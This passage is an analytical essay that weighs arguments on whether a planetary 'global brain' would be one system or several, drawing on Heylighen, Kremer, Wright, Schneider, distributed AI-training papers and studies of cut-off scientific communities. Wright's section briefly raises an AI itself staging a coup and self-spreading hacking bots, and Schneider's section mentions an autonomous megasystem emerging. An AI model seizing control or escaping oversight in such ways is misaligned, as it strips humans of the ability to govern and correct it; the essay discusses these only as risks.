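Heylighen's argument depends on competition, not on a law of the cosmos. He made it in the FAQ he wrote for Principia Cybernetica Web in 2000, in answer to the question "Couldn't the GB [global brain] split into rival GBs?"

1. Two blocs that exchange little will develop at different speeds, even if they start out roughly equal.
2. Technological progress is exponential, so a small difference in speed turns into a large and growing gap.
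3. When everyone can see the gap, the slower bloc comes under pressure to open up to the faster one and adopt what works there.
4. Once it has opened up, the two are no longer separate systems.

His example is the Cold War. The communist and capitalist countries seemed fairly evenly matched for a while, but the communist side fell behind and eventually opened up. He adds that the growing worldwide exchange of goods and ideas makes strict separation harder to maintain.

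One case is weak evidence, and North Korea is an obvious counterexample. It has been far poorer than South Korea for half a century, and its rulers know this but have kept the country closed. So visible failure does not reliably open a bloc. Heylighen could fairly reply that a closed bloc that falls so far behind is no rival to a global brain. The world would still have one main system and a much weaker one, which is close to what he predicted. A closed bloc that kept up would be a harder problem for his argument.

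To see how that could happen, it helps to put the race into a small model. Suppose the leading bloc adds *a* units of knowledge a year, and the follower adds a smaller number, *b*, by its own work. The follower also copies, and it copies more when there is more to copy, at a yearly rate of *f* times the gap. If G is the gap, then:

yearly change in G = a − b − fG

The follower gains more from copying when the gap is larger, so a small gap widens and a large one narrows until the gap settles at G = (a − b)/f.

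In this example, a = 12 and b = 6, so the leader is twice as productive. If *f* is 2, the follower copies at a pace that would close the present gap in six months, and if *f* is 0.1, this would take ten years.

| Copying rate (f) | Where the gap settles | The same gap in the leader's working time | Time to get halfway there from a level start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 units | 3 months | About 4 months |
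| 0.1 | 60 units | 5 years | About 7 years |
| 0 | Nowhere: it grows by 6 units a year | No limit | – |

In both cases with copying, the follower eventually advances at the leader's speed, making 6 units a year itself and copying another 6. The slow copier has to be much further behind before it copies that much. So the gap widens forever, as Heylighen's argument requires, only if there is no copying at all.

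This model may be unfair to Heylighen, because it makes progress linear and he said it is exponential. If the leader's knowledge instead grows by 10 per cent a year, and the follower's own work adds 5 per cent a year to what it knows, the gap in units of knowledge does grow without limit, whatever the copying rate. But the follower's lag in time still settles at a fixed length, about three months if f = 2 and about four years if f = 0.1. With no copying, the follower's knowledge as a share of the leader's halves roughly every fourteen years, and this is the only version in which that share falls towards zero.

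Under competition, then, a bloc that has fallen hopelessly behind has a strong reason to open up, but one that has learned to copy well is three months behind and has very little reason to do anything more. It can read the leader's papers and take apart the leader's products while keeping its own government and plans. Heylighen wrote that the less successful bloc will open up "in order to assimilate its successes", which is a good description of raising *f*. Blocs can do that without giving up separate control, so the last premise doesn't follow.

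A small gap between two blocs is therefore evidence of copying, though perhaps not much, and does not show that they have merged. If the follower's own work brought in 11.7 units a year instead of 6, it would settle 3 units behind even with an *f* of 0.1. When a Chinese AI model trails the best American one by a few months, we cannot tell from the lag alone whether a slow developer is copying quickly or a fast one is copying slowly, and the developers have not come under common control in either case.

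Heylighen's best reply would be that a bloc can't import ideas alone. Engineers have to travel, firms have to adopt foreign standards, and people who read foreign manuals may go on to read foreign newspapers. The Soviet leadership tried to modernise the country in the late 1980s, and the country broke up. That is a serious point, but China began importing foreign technology on a huge scale at the end of the 1970s, and the same party still governs it. Opening up can bring down a separate centre of control or make it stronger, and Heylighen gives no reason to expect that it will always bring it down.

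He also considers only the pressure on the slower bloc and overlooks the leader's choices. In the model, a leader that could cut *f* from 2 to 0.1 would extend its lead from three months to five years, which gives it a strong incentive to restrict exchange.

### More people, more ideas

A third argument for unity is that some goods, such as recipes, are what economists call "nonrival". Any number of families can use the same recipe, while a loaf of bread feeds only one. Inventing a recipe costs no more for a billion users than for ten.

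1. Everyone can use an idea at once, and the cost of inventing it does not depend on how many do.
2. Each person has roughly the same chance of inventing something.
3. So the more people a network connects, the faster every member's stock of ideas grows.
4. Networks that grow faster absorb or outcompete the rest, until there is only one.

The evidence for the first three steps comes largely from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which is not about global brains and does not include the fourth step.

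If each person has the same chance of a useful invention, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Kremer combined this with the old idea, from Thomas Malthus, that before modern times better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. Population can then stand in for technology, and the model has a striking consequence:

growth rate of population = constant × population

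Here the growth rate rises as the population grows, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it stays constant. Estimates of the world's population over the last million years fit this surprisingly well. Growth was below 0.00073 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, about 0.073 per cent from then to 1600, and about 2 per cent in the 1960s. After that the pattern stopped holding, which Kremer attributes to people having fewer children once they become rich enough.

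Many things have increased over the last million years, so a rising curve alone proves little. Kremer's better evidence is a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. People in these regions then had almost no contact with each other for more than eleven thousand years. If the regions all started with similar tools and population densities, the largest had the most inventors and should have been the most advanced when Europeans reached the others.

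Kremer found that order, with the Old World first. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if population made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

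He also worked out what the model implies for the number of people per square kilometre in 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Kremer's model | Estimated density in 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 (set to match) | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.056 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.031 | 0.018–0.074 |

The model gets Australia and Tasmania about right, including their similar population densities, although Australia is a hundred times larger. In the model, both are too small for growth to take off. It is wrong about the Americas by a factor of six. Kremer suggests several reasons, including differences in land quality and his treatment of the Old World as a single region despite very little contact across the Sahara.

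Kremer's population estimates are uncertain. The economist Brad DeLong, in a paper on Equitable Growth, notes that they roughly agree with those of other authorities, but that this doesn't make them correct. The uncertainty matters less for the comparison of regions, since higher estimates for the Americas and Australia would leave the order unchanged. The assumption that technology produced more people rather than more wealth is better supported. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested it on countries before 1500 and found that better technology and better land went with denser populations, but not with noticeably richer ones.

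A harder problem is that a bigger landmass has not only more inventors but also more climates, more plants worth farming and more animals worth taming, and each of these could have produced the same order. The odds of 1 in 24 more or less rule out luck, but not these other causes. With four or five regions, no statistical method will separate them.

The assumption that everyone has the same chance of inventing something is false over shorter periods. Kremer himself mentions the low research output of India and China at the time, and suggests that research depends on income as well as population. The economist Charles Jones pointed out that productivity growth did not speed up in the decades after the Second World War, as it should have under the simple model, since the population was growing. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), Jones built a model of the same long history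 in which more people still produce more ideas, but the biggest factor in the move to modern growth is how well society rewards inventors. Institutions can therefore outweigh the effect of population size over a century, even though size helps over millennia.

The fourth step fails even if we grant Kremer everything, because, as he points out, countries can use technology invented elsewhere. He says Belgium is rich because it has the skills and institutions to do this. It has far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it has access to the inventions of at least as many people. By his account, this works as long as technology can spread between countries at all, however slowly. Ancient Britain, for example, fell behind the continent after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, but immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

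So the benefit of scale comes from access to a shared stock of ideas. The Tasmanians suffered because they had no contact with the mainland, and sharing a ruler with it would not have helped them without boats. Kremer notes that a country may prefer to free-ride on other countries' inventions, which is a reason both to stay in contact and to stay independent. His evidence counts heavily against the survival of sealed blocs, as does the harm to twentieth-century scientists when politics cut them off from their colleagues. But his evidence has almost no bearing on how many controllers there will be.

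The argument may also weaken as AI systems start to do the inventing. Kremer counted people, and a bloc can't easily add more people, but it can add AI researchers by running more copies of a model, without any foreign contact. How much this helps depends on whether the copies have different ideas. A million copies of the same model would probably produce far fewer new ideas than a million independent inventors. If so, a bloc would still gain from contact with foreign researchers, human or AI.

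### Dangers that cross borders

Of the four arguments, only Wright's begins with what could go wrong. He presented its core in a newsletter, *The world's very big AI test* (2023), and based a book on it three years later.

1. Harm from AI in one country can spread to others.
2. Each country fears that if it restrains its own AI while others don't, it will fall behind.
3. So only coordination across the whole planet can keep the technology under control.
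4. So a planetary system of coordination will arise.

His example of harm that spreads is a set of bots that are good at hacking and get better as they move between computers. Someone could release them in one country and bring down networks in fifty. He points out that neither this threat nor the fear of falling behind depends on a science-fiction scenario.

To use made-up numbers, suppose each of two blocs can gain 4 points by racing ahead with a dangerous technology, but its racing does 3 points of expected damage to every bloc, itself included. If neither races, both score 0. If one races, it scores 1 and the other scores −3. If both race, each scores −2. Whatever the other bloc does, racing is better by 1 point, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. A binding agreement not to race would help both, but without one neither has a reason to stop.

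This argument makes a good case that coordination is necessary. In *But China!*, a 2026 Sinica Podcast interview with Wright, the host Kaiser Kuo sums up the book as claiming that a global brain has become necessary because no realistic alternative can safeguard human interests. But "necessary" here means necessary for things to go well, and needing a global brain does not bring one about.

Coordination is necessary because each country would rather keep racing, which also makes coordination hard to achieve. In 2023 Wright listed the hostility between the United States and China as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of monitoring AI research. Without monitoring, neither side can trust an agreement. He took some comfort from the fact that training large models uses so much computing power that it is difficult to hide. He quoted the investor Ian Hogarth, who thought governments had until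 the end of that year to take control by regulating access to the most advanced hardware. Governments reached no international agreement to do so that year.

Yet Wright writes in the book, "There's going to be a global brain in the end," a passage the host reads aloud in *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks people can still choose whether to build it carefully and together, which he calls the easy way, or hastily in a crisis, which he calls the hard way. The easy way requires adversaries to understand each other better, and he says he can't be as optimistic about it as Teilhard, who believed God was on his side. The hard way might be a coup by someone who controls a powerful AI, or by the AI itself.

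He borrows here from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the word "singleton" for any single mechanism of global coordination, from a loose world democracy to a totalitarian state. Wright thinks some version of this is very likely. His argument here differs from the one about necessity and is better for prediction. It works by elimination, since either countries agree to coordinate or somebody wins.

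Those aren't the only two possibilities. The rivals might also fail to agree without any of them winning. Wright himself described this in 2023 as "another long cold war" in which AI develops amid secrecy and suspicion. He also cites a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on how a country might respond if a rival were about to build a vastly superior AI, such as by bombing the rival's data centres or attacking them through the network. If leaders believe that threat, it could prevent a takeover for a long time and keep several powers in place. If things went badly enough, there might be no working global network left.

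Wright also draws confidence from the direction of history, from cells to bodies and from bands of people to states. He notes that multicellular life evolved several times independently, which suggests a strong push towards it. That push may well be real, but as with Turchin's metasystem transitions, it produced many rival organisms rather than one.

If governments do manage to coordinate, it isn't obvious how much unity they would need. When Wright wrote in 2023, *The Economist* had just published a piece proposing an international agency for AI. One possible model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a softer one was the International Civil Aviation Organization. Hostile countries can follow the same rules for airliners, as they can for internet addresses. Wright wants only as much central power as is needed to keep the technology under control.

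He could answer that AI is a much bigger subject than air traffic. To control it, inspectors might have to enter data centres, count chips and set limits on military systems, all of which rival blocs would otherwise fight over. Such an agreement, if someone could enforce it, would amount to common control over an important part of the network. The inspections, at least, have a precedent. By the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet officers were visiting each other's bases to check that missiles had been scrapped, while both countries kept thousands of others ready to fire at each other.

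## The arguments that it would be several

The arguments for several global brains imply different divisions. In 1993 three cyberneticists predicted that most people would decline to join. Schneider's account of AI companies suggests one global brain per company, while the rivalry between the United States and China suggests one per bloc. The speed of light may keep distant machines from working closely together. Experiments also suggest that groups solve some hard problems better when partly divided, which would be a reason to want several global brains as well as to expect them.

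### The people who stay outside

In 2000, Heylighen thought a split into rival global brains was very unlikely. But in 1993, he, Turchin and Joslyn had thought it unlikely that all of humanity would unite into a single "super-being". Their argument, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, has three steps.

1. Life grows like a pyramid. New levels appear at the top, but the base gets wider, not narrower.
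2. People differ in how much they want to join a larger being, and joining has to be voluntary.
3. So only a part of humanity, probably a small part, will join.

They imagined that a super-being would consist of people whose nervous systems connect directly to machines and to each other, a much more intimate link than a computer network. It could therefore survive the death of any one body. They offered this as a route to immortality, but thought many people would not want it.

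The first premise is sound. Bacteria and plankton did not disappear when animals evolved, and humans make up only about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's living matter. But while the pyramid shows that many organisms stay outside the top level, it doesn't show how many beings are at that level. One super-being and several billion people who chose not to join it would also fit the argument. The three men left open whether the result would be a single being or a society of them.

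The same page undermines the second premise by predicting that the integrated part of humanity will ultimately control the universe. Most of the argument comes almost word for word from Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which Turchin and Joslyn wrote in 1989. Turchin and Joslyn call the people who stay outside "human plankton" and say that they will not be able to compete. People would be formally free to refuse, but at a serious disadvantage. By 2000 Heylighen had concluded in his FAQ for Principia Cybernetica Web that participants in a global brain would gain such an advantage that the others would have to imitate them, apart from a few who resembled hermits or people who refuse to own a telephone.

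The two predictions are compatible, even though the FAQ lists "super-being" as Turchin's name for the global superorganism, because they concern different kinds of integration. The manifesto distinguishes integration in "width", in which cultures grow together into a world society with a world government, from integration in "depth", in which individual people physically merge. The 1993 page doubts that everyone will merge in depth, while the FAQ doubts that the network will split in width. Both could be right if nearly everyone used the same internet but very few people had their brains wired together.

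The expected number of refusals did change, probably because using a web browser is a much smaller commitment than joining a shared nervous system. So the 1993 argument gives almost no support to the idea of rival global brains. Turchin and Joslyn firmly favored unity in width. In October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall fell, they predicted a world government.

### One brain per company

Schneider's definition of a global brain allows for several. To a first approximation, she says, it is a "hyperintelligent" artificial system, one that outperforms people either at everything or, like current chatbots, at some things while doing poorly at others. It must also meet five conditions.

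1. It is a complex adaptive system, like an economy. Its parts learn and adjust to each other, and the whole does things that are hard to predict from the parts.
2. It draws on a significant amount of what is on the internet.
3. It has many of the human brain's abilities, such as attention, memory and face recognition.
4. It includes nodes, such as data centres, sensors and people.
5. It is autonomous, or an organisation controls it (the "leashed in" kind), or some mixture of the two.

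Two systems could meet all five conditions at once, which is why Schneider can write of "one or more" global brains. They could draw on the same web pages and even include the same people, and this overlap is part of her network identification problem.

She expects companies to build the first candidates, which she calls "proprietary AI megasystems". In such a system, a company's services share data and AI models, adjust to each other in real time and serve goals that the company sets centrally. This improves the services and makes it harder for customers to leave. Schneider calls the result a "soft monopoly". In her main example, Google handles about 92 per cent of all searches, and someone whose colleagues all edit their documents in Google Docs can't really opt out.

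On this view, global brains would be divided by company rather than by country. Alphabet's system would have nodes in Brazil, India and Germany, while its main rival might have its headquarters near Alphabet's.

The same reasoning could also lead to a single global brain. If every service a company adds makes the next one harder to refuse, the biggest company might end up providing them all. That hasn't happened so far. Google's share of searches has not given it a similar share of online shopping or social media, and it has hardly any users in mainland China, where the government blocks it. China's block also shows that regional borders still matter, because a government can decide which companies' systems its citizens may join.

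Company borders are also less stable than national ones. Two megasystems can become one as soon as their owners merge, and a court can order a company to split. In an emergency, a government can direct rival companies without changing who owns them. In early 1942 the American government halted the production of civilian cars, and manufacturers that had competed for decades built tanks and aircraft to its orders. They remained separate companies, but the government controlled their weapons production. Schneider expects authoritarian states in particular to want tight control over any global brain within reach. If she is right, we can work out how many systems there are in normal times by counting companies, but counting governments may be more informative in a crisis.

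Schneider fears that an autonomous system could emerge from the services of competing companies, and she calls such a system a "hybrid megasystem". As a warning, she cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players competed at hide-and-seek and learned to seize objects and use them against each other.

OpenAI's experiment is better evidence for factions than for a merger. Its programmers gave all the players on a team the same score and gave the other team the opposite score. Players cooperated with their teammates and never with their opponents. If companies train their AI agents to serve the company, we should expect much the same behavior. Schneider does mention "warring factions" as a possible outcome, along with alliances that cut across companies.

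### States that will not rely on a rival

Governments have reasons of their own to keep systems apart.

1. A state that relies on a rival's AI gives the rival a chance to spy on it, mislead it or cut it off.
2. So states that can afford their own systems will build them.
3. Different political orders will shape these systems for different purposes.
4. So the systems will remain separate.

Satellite navigation is good evidence for the first two steps. The American military runs GPS and lets anyone use it for free. Russia, China and the European Union have each spent heavily on their own global systems anyway, although most EU members are American allies. The motive to build their own should be stronger for AI, because a GPS receiver only picks up signals, whereas people who use a foreign chatbot tell it what they are working on.

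But an ordinary phone combines signals from all four navigation systems to get a more accurate position. If one government switched its satellites off, the phone would still work with the other three. Most countries have no global system, because they cannot afford one or don't think it worth the money. The argument therefore implies a handful of controllers, with everyone else choosing among them.

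The step about political orders is weaker. In *After The AI Revolution*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Jacob Dreyer says he thinks the United States and China are growing more alike for now, because China has become more capitalist, the American state has become more authoritarian, and both pursue the same technology with the same mathematics. Once AI becomes powerful enough, he expects it to "refract" them into separate futures, as a prism does light. American AI would push at the frontiers of knowledge, while Chinese AI would serve the state's social goals, for example by diagnosing patients in villages without doctors or tutoring children who have too few teachers. He expects the paths to diverge even if the underlying technology is similar, because local policy, public expectations and industry structure would reinforce each of them.

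Dreyer's evidence consists mostly of generalisations about national character, such as his remark that in America the brilliant thrive and the average suffer, while in China the reverse is true. But American companies also sell AI tutors, and Chinese laboratories also work at the frontier. Even if he is right about the purposes, one system can serve different purposes, as an electricity grid can supply both a hospital and a steelworks. Countries with similar values can also keep separate systems, as Canada and Australia do with their governments. Distrust gives states a reason to keep control in their own hands, so the argument doesn't need the third step.

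The usual reply is that rivals depend on each other too much to separate. Heylighen added in the FAQ that a common network would help people resolve their differences, make it harder for authoritarian regimes to plan a war, and give people less to fight over by making the economy more efficient.

Dependence makes a break more damaging, which must sometimes prevent one, but it also gives each side a reason to become less dependent, as the European Union did with Russian gas. Russia supplied more than 40 per cent of the EU's imported gas in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it cut its deliveries and European buyers looked elsewhere, and by 2023 its share was below 15 per cent. The change was painful, and fear of it had probably made European governments more cautious for years, but decades of trade had not given the two sides a common policy on Ukraine. Advanced chips are harder to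 replace than gas, so export controls on them do more damage but also give the buyer a stronger reason to learn to make its own.

### A tenth of a second

Even if every government wanted a single global brain, distance would delay the signals between its parts. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away. A signal therefore takes about a tenth of a second each way, and better engineering can't make it travel faster through the same glass.

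One argument is that parts have to exchange messages quickly and constantly to think as one, and that distant parts can't, so a planetary network would break up into regional minds. The delay in sending messages over long distances hardly matters to people, who take about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, but it could matter a lot to machines. Chips in the same data centre can reach each other in a few microseconds, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, while a round trip over the internet takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A machine that had to wait ten thousand times longer for a distant partner than for a neighbour might do nearly all its thinking with its neighbours.

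Engineers who train a single AI model on widely separated machines have tested the first of these premises. In ordinary training, each group of chips has a copy of the model and works on different text. After each step, which takes less than a second, the groups average their corrections so that all the copies stay identical. Avraham and colleagues estimate that one such exchange over home internet connections would take tens of minutes. Almost all of that time is due to limited bandwidth rather than the signal's travel time, because the groups have to exchange tens of gigabytes. Engineers can therefore shorten the exchange by sending less data.

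One way is to meet less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains alone for many steps and then reports only how far its weights have moved. With M groups, the average movement is:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)

θ stands for the weights that all the groups started from, and θₘ for group m's weights after it has trained alone. Suppose one weight starts at 10, and two groups move it to 8 and 9. Then Δ is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and in the simplest version both groups continue from 8.5. In practice, a further formula determines how far to follow Δ. Thirty steps now need one exchange instead of thirty. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that methods of this kind can reduce communication by as much as a factor of 500, and that two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had already used them to train models of about ten billion weights on chips on different continents.

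*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger run, in which volunteers trained a model of 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections in return for rewards. At least 70 participants took part during the run, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round. In each round they computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results compressed by a factor of more than 146, so the chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. A signal would have taken about one six-thousandth of a round to travel to the opposite side of the Earth and back.

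The finished model, trained on about half as much text as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for the Meta model, which was trained in a conventional data centre. It did slightly worse on several other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so roughly matching it still left the new model a long way from the frontier. The training run was also small, with at most 20 participants in a round and a standard contribution of eight chips each. Meta used 16,384 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model.

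The parts also do not have to keep in step. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the training work among eight groups of chips at Google, and a central program merged the results without waiting for slow or broken groups. Their models had up to nine billion weights and did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones, but training them took about a hundredth of the communication. In a simulation of frequent failures among 1.2 million chips, the system did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the conventional method. A group that dropped out could rejoin with old weights and catch up.

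*Subspace Networks* (2025) split a single model of eight billion weights across North America, Europe and Asia. No two consecutive layers of its 32 were in the same region, so a piece of text had to change regions 31 times to get through the model once. With heavy compression, training was as fast as in a single region, although the connections were about a hundred times slower. Without compression, it took 13 times as long.

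This worked because many pieces of text move through the model at once during training, as on an assembly line, so it doesn't matter much how long each one takes. Answering a question is different because a language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and each depends on the last. At a twentieth of a second per crossing, 31 crossings would take about a second and a half for every word, so it makes far more sense to put a complete copy of the model in each region.

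Because of distance, the parts of a planetary system would respond separately within milliseconds, but the system could still learn as a whole over minutes, much like the rooms in Simon's building.

Common control has survived much longer delays. Britain governed India when a letter from London took months to arrive. But delay does cause mistakes. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their governments signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Machines that fight or trade in microseconds could make the same kind of mistake within a tenth of a second. That is a reason to give local parts some freedom and good standing orders, but it doesn't make them rivals.

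Who controls a jointly trained model depends on how the engineers design the run. Lidin and colleagues published their model's weights, so anyone, including two hostile governments, could take a copy and develop it separately. In a run by Avraham and colleagues, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights over 40 days, at 63 per cent of a data centre's efficiency. Each machine held only one of the model's seven sections, so that no participant would ever have the whole. If two blocs trained a model this way, neither could leave with a working copy. They would depend on each other, though they could still disagree about what to use the model for.

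### When division helps

In 2007 the political scientist David Lazer and the computer scientist Allan Friedman published a simulation in which a group searched for good solutions to a complex problem. Each member either copied a more successful neighbour or tried a small change. Groups with efficient communication did better at first but ended up with worse solutions, because their members soon copied the same fairly good idea and stopped looking for better ones.

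Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested a related idea on people. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* gives the number of participants as 144 students in Montpellier, which makes 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to mix a remedy for an imaginary virus, using three ingredients at a time. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, from A1 to A3 and from B1 to B3. Students needed both A3 and B3 to go further.

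In half of the groups, everyone saw all the others' remedies after every attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and members of a pair saw each other's remedies. From the 36th attempt on, people occasionally visited another pair.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Discovered B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Discovered both | 0% | 58.3% |

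Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both ingredients, and all seven went on to combine them into something better. None of the twelve fully connected groups found both. If the arrangement had made no difference, the chance that all seven successful groups would be partly connected would be about 1 in 440. The fully connected groups reached their best remedy after only 35 attempts on average. Once one path was giving good results, hardly anyone wanted to start the other from the beginning.

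An experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in 2012 had the opposite result. Their players looked for the most rewarding spot on a map, and the better-connected groups did better, although the map had several peaks on which a group could get stuck. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the kind of problem. On the map, a player could jump from any spot to any other, so one lucky guess could free the whole group. In the remedy game, nobody could jump to B3 without first finding B1 and B2. This is plausible, but it means that Derex and Boyd had built a need for two separate paths into their game. Their experiment shows that people fall into the trap when there is one, but it doesn't show how often real problems contain it.

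Derex, Perreault and Boyd's *Divide and conquer* (2018) simulated 600 people, split into 1, 5, 10 or 60 groups, and varied how many different items a person had to know to improve an invention. For an invention of complexity C, the minimum was Cʳ. At r = 1, someone who had followed a single path always knew enough, and one big group did best. At r = 1.3, improving an invention of complexity 3 took about four items, one more than a single path supplies, and five groups did best. At r = 1.6, it took about six, and ten groups did best. Sixty groups of ten people never did best, because so few people saw each invention that groups kept losing the complicated ones.

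None of this favours sealed blocs. In the remedy game, the pairs were isolated from one another for the first 35 attempts and did worse than the fully connected groups. They overtook those groups only after the visits began. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so the visitors had nothing new to bring. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but one path looked better when they met and everybody switched to it. A group needs different ideas, some contact, and members who don't abandon their own ideas too soon after that contact.

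Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of research on animals, humans and machines, gives the example of the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa. One researcher counted 32 medicinal plants that they use, but no single person knows all of them. Different camps have different knowledge and exchange it from time to time.

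Too much contact can destroy the benefit. In the 2018 simulation, the advantage of having ten groups shrank as more people travelled between them. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports another simulation in which people shifted suddenly from many skills at a low level to fewer skills at a high level once they had about five contacts each. The exact threshold is specific to that model, but people online can easily have hundreds of contacts.

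Derex and Boyd point out that division matters only if new ideas spread between groups more slowly than each group produces them. Rival blocs that take ten years to absorb each other's discoveries have plenty of time to develop different approaches. If they take only a few months, they may end up like the two groups that switched to the same path, even while their governments remain opposed.

Division also may not require separate controllers. One company can tell three teams to work on the same problem for a year without talking to each other. Heylighen thought that a single global brain would get its intelligence from the variety of its members, and that it would be no smarter than one person if everyone made the same choices. Thinking well can even conflict with acting together. *Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks, concludes that full connection may help people's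 memories and beliefs converge, while partial connection may help them invent. A single controller might need both kinds of connection at different times.

The best case for separate controllers comes from history. Derex and colleagues cite Jared Diamond, who argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* that Europe benefited from being divided into competing states, because ideas could cross its internal borders but no ruler could stop an innovation everywhere. In Diamond's best-known example, the king of Portugal turned Columbus down, but Columbus eventually got his ships from Spain. In China, a single court was able to end the great ocean voyages of the fifteenth century. A company with three independent teams has Europe's variety, but one decision at the top can close all three, as in China. Wright would see that as an advantage, since he is worried about a technology that somebody may need to stop.

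## What happened when scientific communities were cut off

In Derex and Boyd's remedy game, partly separated groups beat fully connected ones, but students mixing imaginary medicines are a poor model of a scientific community. Economists have studied three real separations. The First World War and the boycott that followed divided Western science into two camps. Soviet rule kept Soviet mathematicians apart from American ones for decades. Communist countries translated few Western books. In each case, the economists compared people or countries that the change affected strongly with those it affected less.

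### The war and the boycott

Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto supporting the German army's conduct in Belgium. After the war, Allied scientists responded with a boycott. Their new International Research Council kept scientists from Germany and its former allies out of every international conference in 1919 and about half in 1925. The boycott officially ended in June 1926.

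In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured how long journals took to arrive, using the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each issue when they received it. Before the First World War, a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in 1923 it still took about 100. The delivery time for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. German papers still arrived, but often too late to be much use to anyone working on the same problem.

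Iaria and colleagues then looked at the recent research cited by papers published in 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930. They sorted the citations by whether the research came from the author's own country, allied countries or the enemy camp. After 1914, the enemy camp's share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85 per cent.

This figure combines the fall in citations to enemy research with the rise in citations to home research, so it doesn't measure the fall in the enemy share alone. For the most important 1 per cent of research, the same method gives a decline of 131 per cent, which would be impossible for a single share. Since a paper's three citation shares add up to about one, the estimates imply that the enemy camp's share roughly halved, from about 26 per cent before the war to an average of about 14 per cent after 1914. It was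 lowest around the end of the war, at about 7 per cent.

Ignorance of enemy papers explains the fall in citations better than a refusal to cite them does. If scientists had read the papers and refused to cite them, they should also have stopped citing enemy papers from before the war, and they didn't. Scientists in neutral countries also went on citing foreign research much as before.

The two camps also began to work on different topics. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using a program that treats words as similar if they tend to occur in the same contexts, as "manifold" and "topology" do. After 1914, the similarity between papers from opposite camps fell by about half a standard deviation, relative to papers from the same country. This result hardly changed when they left out the chemists, many of whom were developing poison gas. Similarity rose again during the 1920s but did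 not return to its pre-war level until 1930.

To estimate the harm, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914. They compared fields that had relied on top foreign research with fields that had relied on top research from home. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to top research were to work from what became the enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. For scientists in fields like biochemistry, the already small chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell almost to zero, although this estimate rests on only 234 nominees.

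Access to the very best work mattered most. Iaria and colleagues estimated a loss about twice as large when they defined top research as the top 1 per cent of papers rather than the top 3 per cent. Because a few papers accounted for much of the value, counting links between blocs can be misleading.

War disrupts science in many other ways, but the loss remained when Iaria and colleagues compared fields within the same camp, controlled for deaths and fighting in each country, and checked more than 6,500 obituaries to make sure that scientists who had relied on foreign work weren't simply more likely to die. However, scientists who had relied on research from allied countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on enemy research. In the main comparison, a difference this large would arise by chance about 14 per cent of the time even if the true losses were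 equal. Some stricter comparisons separate the groups more clearly, and the loss among those who had relied on allies faded, while the loss among those who had relied on enemies lasted until at least 1930. The evidence that losing foreign research reduced scientists' output is therefore good, but it is less certain how much of the loss came from the hostility between the camps and how much from general wartime disorder.

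### Soviet mathematics

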